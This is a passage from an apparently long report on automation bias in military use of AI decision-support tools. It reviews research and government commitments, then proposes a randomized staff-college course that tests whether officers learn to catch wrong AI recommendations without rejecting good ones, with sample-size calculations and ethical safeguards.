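Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations are often insufficient and that getting users to check for themselves is the most promising remedy. The experiments with forcing functions and the dashboard support this. But the most common measure in the 35 studies was agreement with wrong recommendations, which falls whenever people become less willing to follow advice, whether right or wrong. Romeo and Conti also selected studies about automation bias or overreliance, so they were unlikely to find much evidence on how remedies affect people who already trust AI too little.

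The benefits described above were measured during or after a remedy, but none in a follow-up weeks later. This may not matter for a change to the screen, as long as the change stays in place. It matters a great deal for training, because the effect has to last until the aid fails, which happens rarely. Bahner and colleagues' experiment came closest to testing people on a new problem, and it found that practice with missed alarms did not carry over to wrong diagnoses from the same aid.

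Evidence from military personnel is even scarcer. One of the defence studies in the review, by Tatasciore and Loft, simulated missions with uninhabited vehicles, but the 160 participants were undergraduates. Feedback meant to calibrate their trust did not help them recognise wrong recommendations. The cyber-intelligence dissertation concerns military work, but soldiers may not have taken part. The clearest test of an interface change on military personnel involved Israeli soldiers and measured aversion to AI.

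Remedies that make people more suspicious of AI may be the wrong choice for some military users. In *Confiance et biais d'automatisation* (Marchand, Maille and colleagues, 2024), 37 French student pilots and 37 operational pilots chose between information from a human and from an AI during a simulated ground-attack mission. The researchers told them each source's reliability, which ranged from 20% to 90%. When the two sources were equally reliable, both groups preferred the human, and the operational pilots' preference was stronger. Training that made these pilots warier of AI could reduce their commission errors but also lead them to ignore an AI that was more reliable than the human.

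## Designing a course that measures and corrects reliance on AI

Dozens of governments have agreed to train their armed forces against automation bias, but published accounts of military courses do not show whether such training works. Course designers could test this on their own trainees. With 126 trainees, half of them in a comparison group, they could detect a large fall in how often trainees accept wrong advice. They would need more than twice as many to check that trainees had not also begun to reject good advice.

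### What armed forces have undertaken to teach

The most direct commitment is in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States developed and which became public in The Hague in February 2023. By that November, 47 states had endorsed it, according to Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*. Under its paragraph G, states should train everyone who uses military AI or approves its use. The training should give people enough understanding of a system's capabilities and limitations to make informed judgements and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain that the declaration covers decision support as well as weapons. (Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped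 to develop it.)

The declaration is not legally binding, and it sets no standard for judging whether the training has worked. Steene and Jenks write that understanding a system will in itself reduce automation bias. That is far from certain, since wrong advice still misled the Pakistani doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on language models. Paragraph G names only automation bias, although its call for informed judgement could also cover people who reject good advice.

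Recent American policy has focused on getting more people to use AI. In its January strategy memorandum, the Department of War (2026) told commanders that "speed wins" and ordered officials to track adoption rates. Exercises that do not meaningfully include AI face a review of their funding. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports an official's statement in September that up to 2 million people a week were using GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial AI models, whereas perhaps 80,000 people in the whole department had used AI before it. The memorandum does not mention automation bias, and usage figures would not reveal it, because a unit that checks every recommendation may use the software as often as one that checks none.

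In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to develop a curriculum on AI for national security. The curriculum should teach people to use AI in line with official guidance and to know its capabilities and limitations. The memorandum also orders standard methods for testing AI systems, but it doesn't order any for testing the people who use them.

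The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, the doctrine warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". It also describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. People who monitor have to notice mistakes that trigger no alert, so omission errors would matter more. Officers who had practised only accepting and rejecting recommendations would be poorly prepared to monitor such systems.

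More practical recommendations come from CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University:

- Commanders should set the time, place and circumstances in which their units may use a DSS.
- Operators should receive thorough training, and those involved in lethal operations should pass an examination for their role.
- Units should go through regular certification and share performance figures with analysts.
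- Each unit should have a responsible-AI officer, who spreads knowledge about AI and reports incidents.
- That officer should record both faults in the software and mistakes by its users.

Incident records would help trainers as well as investigators. They would show what kinds of mistakes the software makes in real work and give some idea of how often, so trainers would not have to invent mistakes for a course.

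The Pentagon may not have the staff for this. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, of ten officials working on ten AI projects. Three of the officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Without monitoring, there would be few incidents to record. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which helps teach the department's guidelines, had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest.

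### What academies and services teach

West Point cadets learn about AI, and some have practised with an AI adviser or with software that scores the ethics of tactical decisions. However, the published accounts do not compare cadets who received this teaching with classmates who did not. The Marine Corps requires a 45-minute online module, according to the blog post *every marine ai warrior* (2026). That is long enough to explain automation bias but leaves little time to practise spotting wrong advice. *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, November 2026) describes similar plans for the Pentagon's cybersecurity workforce.

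*Assessing Algorithmic Influence In Military Education* describes in more detail a semester-long military ethics course for officer cadets at Ludovika University of Public Service in Hungary. The cadets make decisions in a simulation called Major Plato. A language model generates the consequences of each decision and arguments against it, and plays subordinates who seem helpful but sometimes are not.

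The cadets often aimed for whatever the system seemed to reward, according to the analysis of their decisions and explanations. They settled quickly on terms such as "proportionality" and "necessity", even where these did not suit the situation, and repeated their instructions as reasons. This reasoning proved weak when instructors questioned them in the debrief. Some cadets gave better reasons as the semester went on, and several referred to the simulation when explaining decisions in later field exercises. The article describes no comparison group, so the rest of their education could have produced the improvement.

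The article recommends an "assessment firewall", under which instructors grade cadets' reasons and ignore whether their decisions agree with the AI's. It also recommends logging changes to the software, because a change in the language model could raise a cadet's scores between two tests.

*Educating Naval Leaders for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, by Soares, Martins and colleagues at the Portuguese Naval Academy, proposes exercises in which an algorithm offers a flawed or unethical course of action and instructors reward students who challenge it. Students would also practise with their digital systems switched off, for example navigating by the stars. The proposal includes no test results. Soares and colleagues want officers to avoid both blind trust and wholesale rejection. If all the plans were flawed, however, students could earn top marks by objecting to everything, so instructors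 would have to mix in good plans and reward students who accept them.

Amanda Collazzo, an Air Force major, argues in a Modern War Institute article that educators should restrict AI so that future leaders learn to reason without it, as they will have to when an enemy cuts their networks. But students who never use AI get no practice at catching its mistakes. A course can account for her concern by testing trainees both with and without AI.

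### A course that is also an experiment

Suppose a staff college teaches officers to plan supply convoys with a decision-support system that recommends routes and warns of hazards. Each case includes a folder of maps, weather data and reports, and experts agree on the best route before the study begins. When the system recommends a bad route, the folder contains evidence against it, such as an engineer's report that a bridge has collapsed. Without such evidence, the case would not meet Jovchevski and colleagues' test for automation bias.

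The study could run as follows:

| Week | Comparison group | New-training group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 cases without software | The same |
| 2–5 | Usual lessons about AI | Practice with fallible software, and a debrief after each case |
| 6 | 30 cases with software | The same |
| 14 | 30 cases with different software, then 20 without any | The same |
| Afterwards | Full explanation, then the new training | Full explanation |

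The cases in week 1 show how well each officer plans unaided. A computer then assigns officers to the two groups at random, a step the West Point comparison lacked. Both groups should get the same number of hours, or the extra attention given to one group could explain any difference between them.

In the practice sessions, the software is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. After each case, the instructor shows the trainee whether the software was right and what evidence would have revealed this.

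The 30 cases in week 6 contain four kinds of behaviour by the software:

| What the software does | Cases | What the cases measure |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends the right route | 15 | Acceptance of good advice |
| Recommends a wrong route | 5 | Commission errors |
| Gives no alert about a real hazard | 5 | Omission errors |
| Gives no alert when there is no hazard | 5 | False alarms by the trainee |

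In the 20 cases with a recommendation, the trainee studies the folder, chooses a route, rates their confidence from 0 to 100 and gives a one-sentence reason. The recommendation appears only after these steps. The trainee then makes a final choice and again records confidence and a reason. The computer also logs which documents the trainee opened.

That log can show whether trainees who chose the route with the collapsed bridge had opened the engineer's report. Those who never opened it need to practise checking, while those who read it and followed the software anyway need to practise weighing evidence against a recommendation.

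The hazard cases need a different procedure. The trainee follows a convoy as messages arrive, and the software is supposed to raise an alert when a message reports danger. The trainee gives no first answer, because asking whether there is a hazard would prompt them to check for one, and the study is trying to observe whether they check unprompted. Five cases contain no hazard, because trainees would otherwise learn that the software has missed a hazard whenever it gives no alert. A few similar cases in week 1 would show how many hazards trainees notice without the software.

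Asking for a first answer probably also makes both groups more careful than they would be at work, because thinking before seeing the advice reduces overreliance. To check this, the college could add some cases that show the recommendation from the start, and compare how many final decisions are right.

Two raters who do not know which group a trainee is in can grade whether the trainee's reasons refer to the evidence. "The engineers say the bridge is down" does, while "this route balances speed and risk" would fit almost any case. The confidence ratings help show whether trainees have become better at judging or merely more doubtful. If their judgement has improved, their confidence should fall mainly when they are wrong.

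Trainees do not learn their results until after week 14, because a debrief in week 6 would teach the comparison group much of what the other group had learned and shrink the difference between them.

The software in week 14 should make different kinds of mistakes from the software in the practice sessions, because people who had practised with missed alarms were no better at catching wrong diagnoses. Ideally it would also be more accurate, so that trainees who had learned only to distrust the software would lose points by rejecting good advice.

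Trainees complete the final 20 cases without software, which shows whether they still plan as well as they did in week 1. If the new training has weakened or strengthened this skill, the groups will differ. But both groups use software during the study, so testing whether the software itself did harm would require a third group that never used it.

### How many trainees the study needs

In the West Point study's second analysis, members of the public switched to wrong advice in about 18% of the trials in which the AI was wrong, and cadets in about 8%. Suppose that the college wants to detect a fall of that size. By convention, it accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference by chance and wants an 80% chance of finding a real one. The number of wrong-advice trials in each group is then

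n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here 1.96 and 0.84 are the z-values for those two conventions, p₁ is 0.18 and p₂ is 0.08. The result is 7.84 × 0.2212 / 0.01, or about 174.

If each trainee judges five cases with wrong advice, 35 trainees would supply 174 trials. But that assumes the trials are independent. Some people accept wrong advice more readily than others, so five answers from one person contain less information than one answer each from five people. If the correlation between a person's answers is 0.2, the number of trials must grow by a factor of

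1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8

The study therefore needs 174 × 1.8 / 5, or about 63 trainees per group. Adding more cases per trainee helps less and less:

| Wrong-advice cases per trainee | Trainees per group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 174 |
| 5 | 63 |
| 10 | 49 |
| 20 | 42 |

The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption. If it were 0.4, the study would need 91 trainees per group, so the college should estimate the correlation from a pilot. It should also expect people to drop out. Lyu and colleagues lost about a fifth of their recruits in three weeks, and at that rate the college would need to recruit about 79 trainees per group to finish with 63.

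Assuming a fall from 18% to 8% is also optimistic. Those figures come from comparing civilians with cadets, who differed in skill, effort and much else, and four weeks of training may well achieve less. If the trainees are cadets who already accept wrong advice 8% of the time, and the training halves that to 4%, the study needs 198 trainees per group.

An even larger problem is that trainees might learn to reject good advice. This can be measured only in cases where the advice is right and the trainee's first answer was wrong. If trainees' first answers are wrong in 30% of the 15 cases with right advice, each trainee supplies an average of 4.5 useful cases. With 63 trainees per group, acceptance of right advice would have to fall from 50% to 35% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

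In the worked example of 100 decisions, a fall of that size in the acceptance of right advice would mean 3.6 fewer right decisions, while halving the overreliance rate from 20% to 10% would add only 1.4. The college could therefore report success even though its officers were making fewer right decisions overall. Detecting a smaller fall in the acceptance of right advice, from 50% to 40%, would take about 146 trainees per group. Colleges with small classes could reach that number by running the same study over several years or with other academies.

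### Frequent errors and word of mouth

A quarter of the recommendations in week 6 are wrong, which is probably much more than officers would tolerate in a working system. Trainees who see frequent errors become watchful, so they may perform better in the course than at work, where months can pass without an error. If the real software were wrong 2% of the time, a trainee would have to judge 250 recommendations to see five errors. At four minutes each, that would take almost 17 hours.

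A more realistic test would plant a single error in software that trainees use for ordinary coursework all term. Each trainee would supply only one trial, so the college would need 174 trainees per group. Instructors would have to keep the error out of live planning systems, where a false route could get someone killed.

Trainees also talk to each other. If a quarter of the comparison group heard about the planted errors and became as careful as the trained officers, the group's rate would fall from 18% to 15.5%. The college would then need 103 trainees per group instead of 63 to detect the smaller gap.

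Assigning whole classes to one kind of teaching would reduce the gossip, but classmates tend to score alike because they share an instructor. With classes of 15 and a correlation of 0.05 between classmates' scores, the study would need about 107 trainees per group, which is hardly better than putting up with the gossip. An easier precaution is to vary which cases contain the errors, so that a tip about the third convoy won't help the next trainee. The college can also test everyone on the same day and ask them afterwards what they had heard.

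### Rank, consent and promotion

A junior officer may accept a bad recommendation from an AI tool because a superior likes the tool. To find out how often this happens, the study could state in some randomly chosen cases that the commander favours the recommended route. If trainees accept more wrong advice in those cases than in the others, some of their apparent deference to the machine is deference to rank, and teaching them how algorithms fail would do little to reduce it.

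Trainees should enter their answers privately, and the instructors who grade them for the course should see only group results. Otherwise some trainees will give the answers they think their instructors want.

The study also involves deception, since the software presents wrong routes as good advice. The college can limit the deception by telling everyone at the start that the software makes mistakes, without saying when. This may make trainees warier, but officers should know that any real system makes mistakes too. After week 14, every trainee should learn which recommendations were false and why, so that no one leaves with a wrong idea about a route or a piece of equipment.

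Military trainees may find it hard to refuse when a superior asks them to take part in research. The college can make the lessons and exercises compulsory but let trainees decide whether researchers may use their results. Someone outside the chain of command should ask for their consent, and their superiors should not learn who refused.

Individual scores are a particular danger because a promotion board might want them and could easily promote the wrong officer as a result. Five wrong-advice cases are enough to compare groups of 63 but too few to assess one person reliably. Someone who accepts wrong advice 18% of the time in the long run has a 37% chance of accepting none of the five, while someone with a long-run rate of 8% has a 34% chance of accepting at least one.

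Using the scores for promotion would also change how trainees behave. If the board looked only at how often trainees accepted wrong advice, their safest strategy would be to reject all advice. The cadets at Ludovika adapted to what they thought the software rewarded, and officers with a career at stake would have even more reason to do the same.

CSET's proposed examination for operators in lethal operations requires individual scores, so it should be separate from the study and much longer. With 50 wrong-advice cases, the two officers above would average about nine and four errors. That difference is clearer, though chance could still reverse their order. The examination should also count how often the operator rejects good advice.

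### Command teams and civilian leaders

In a headquarters, several people have a chance to catch a wrong recommendation. Instructors can adapt the convoy exercise for a team of five. Each member privately chooses a route, the team sees the recommendation and discusses it, and the commander decides. The private answers show whether anyone had the right route before the discussion, and a recording shows whether that person spoke up and how the commander responded. The team needs better checking if nobody spotted the collapsed bridge, but if a lieutenant spotted it and kept quiet, the problem is how the commander runs the discussion.

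Such a study needs many participants because each team makes only one decision per case. Under the same assumptions, it would need 63 teams per group, or 630 people in all. A single college could hardly recruit that many for one study, but it could instead measure how often individuals raise objections, which may take fewer teams.

Companies and government departments could use the same design with their own decisions. Organisers would need cases with known outcomes, such as old sales forecasts or grant applications, disguised so that participants could not recall the results. An executive programme with 30 places per course would reach a total of 126 participants during its fifth course. The organisers could promise the comparison group the new training after the final test, so that nobody who had paid for the programme missed it.

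Senior leaders mostly read what their staff have prepared, so their cases should include briefings as well as direct recommendations. In some briefings, an AI summary would omit a doubt the analyst had expressed in the original. The organisers could count how often participants asked to see the original or asked what could make the conclusion wrong. They should also include faithful summaries, since leaders don't have time to read the original of every document.

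Decisions about whether to use military force rarely have an agreed answer, so error rates are of little use in judging them. Yee-Kuang Heng argues that governments should prepare for AI in such decisions by strengthening three things together: education, the habit of challenging assumptions, and institutions with audit trails and contacts outside their own agency. A course could test the habit of challenging assumptions by giving a cabinet-style group an AI assessment with an unstated assumption and recording whether anyone identifies it before the group decides.

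### Training compared with procedure

Many of the failures in real operations had causes that training individuals could not fix. Before the strike on the school at Minab, an analyst's correction never reached the targeting database. The Lavender witnesses described orders that made careful checking unnecessary.

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that placing a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security. She wants militaries to design their systems, organisations and doctrine around human biases. In one of her examples, Navy pilots keep their hands off the control stick while a catapult launches their F/A-18 from a carrier, because the flight computer sets the angle more safely than they can. This rule is in the Navy's flight manual, so pilots do not have to judge during the launch whether to trust the computer.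 The manual also requires them to monitor the launch closely.

A rough calculation suggests that a procedure requiring a second review can prevent more mistakes than training. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains ten mistakes and a reviewer accepts 18% of them. One reviewer lets 1.8 mistakes through on average, and training that lowers the rate to 8% reduces this to 0.8. Adding a second untrained reviewer with the power to reject targets instead reduces it to 0.3 (10 × 0.18 × 0.18), as long as the two work independently.

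But independent review is hard to achieve. Two reviewers who consult the same outdated database will miss the same school, and the second may approve a target because the first already has. A second reviewer also doubles the staff needed and will wrongly reject some valid targets. Procedures do not always help either, as the Army showed when it made automatic engagement the default for its Patriot batteries.

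Training and procedure also depend on each other. A compulsory check achieves little if the reviewer cannot recognise an error, and a well-trained reviewer with 20 seconds per target has no time to use that training. CSET recommends combining the two, with qualified operators working in units that undergo regular certification.

The staff college could compare training with a compulsory check by adding the check to its experiment. For half of the trainees in each group, the software would not approve a route until they had opened two source documents. With 32 trainees in each of the four combinations, 128 in all, the college could measure the effect of the training and of the check, provided that neither changed how well the other worked. To find out whether they strengthen each other, it would need about four times as many trainees. If the check alone prevented most of the errors, a headquarters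 could introduce it in a software update instead of retraining staff every time people moved to new posts.
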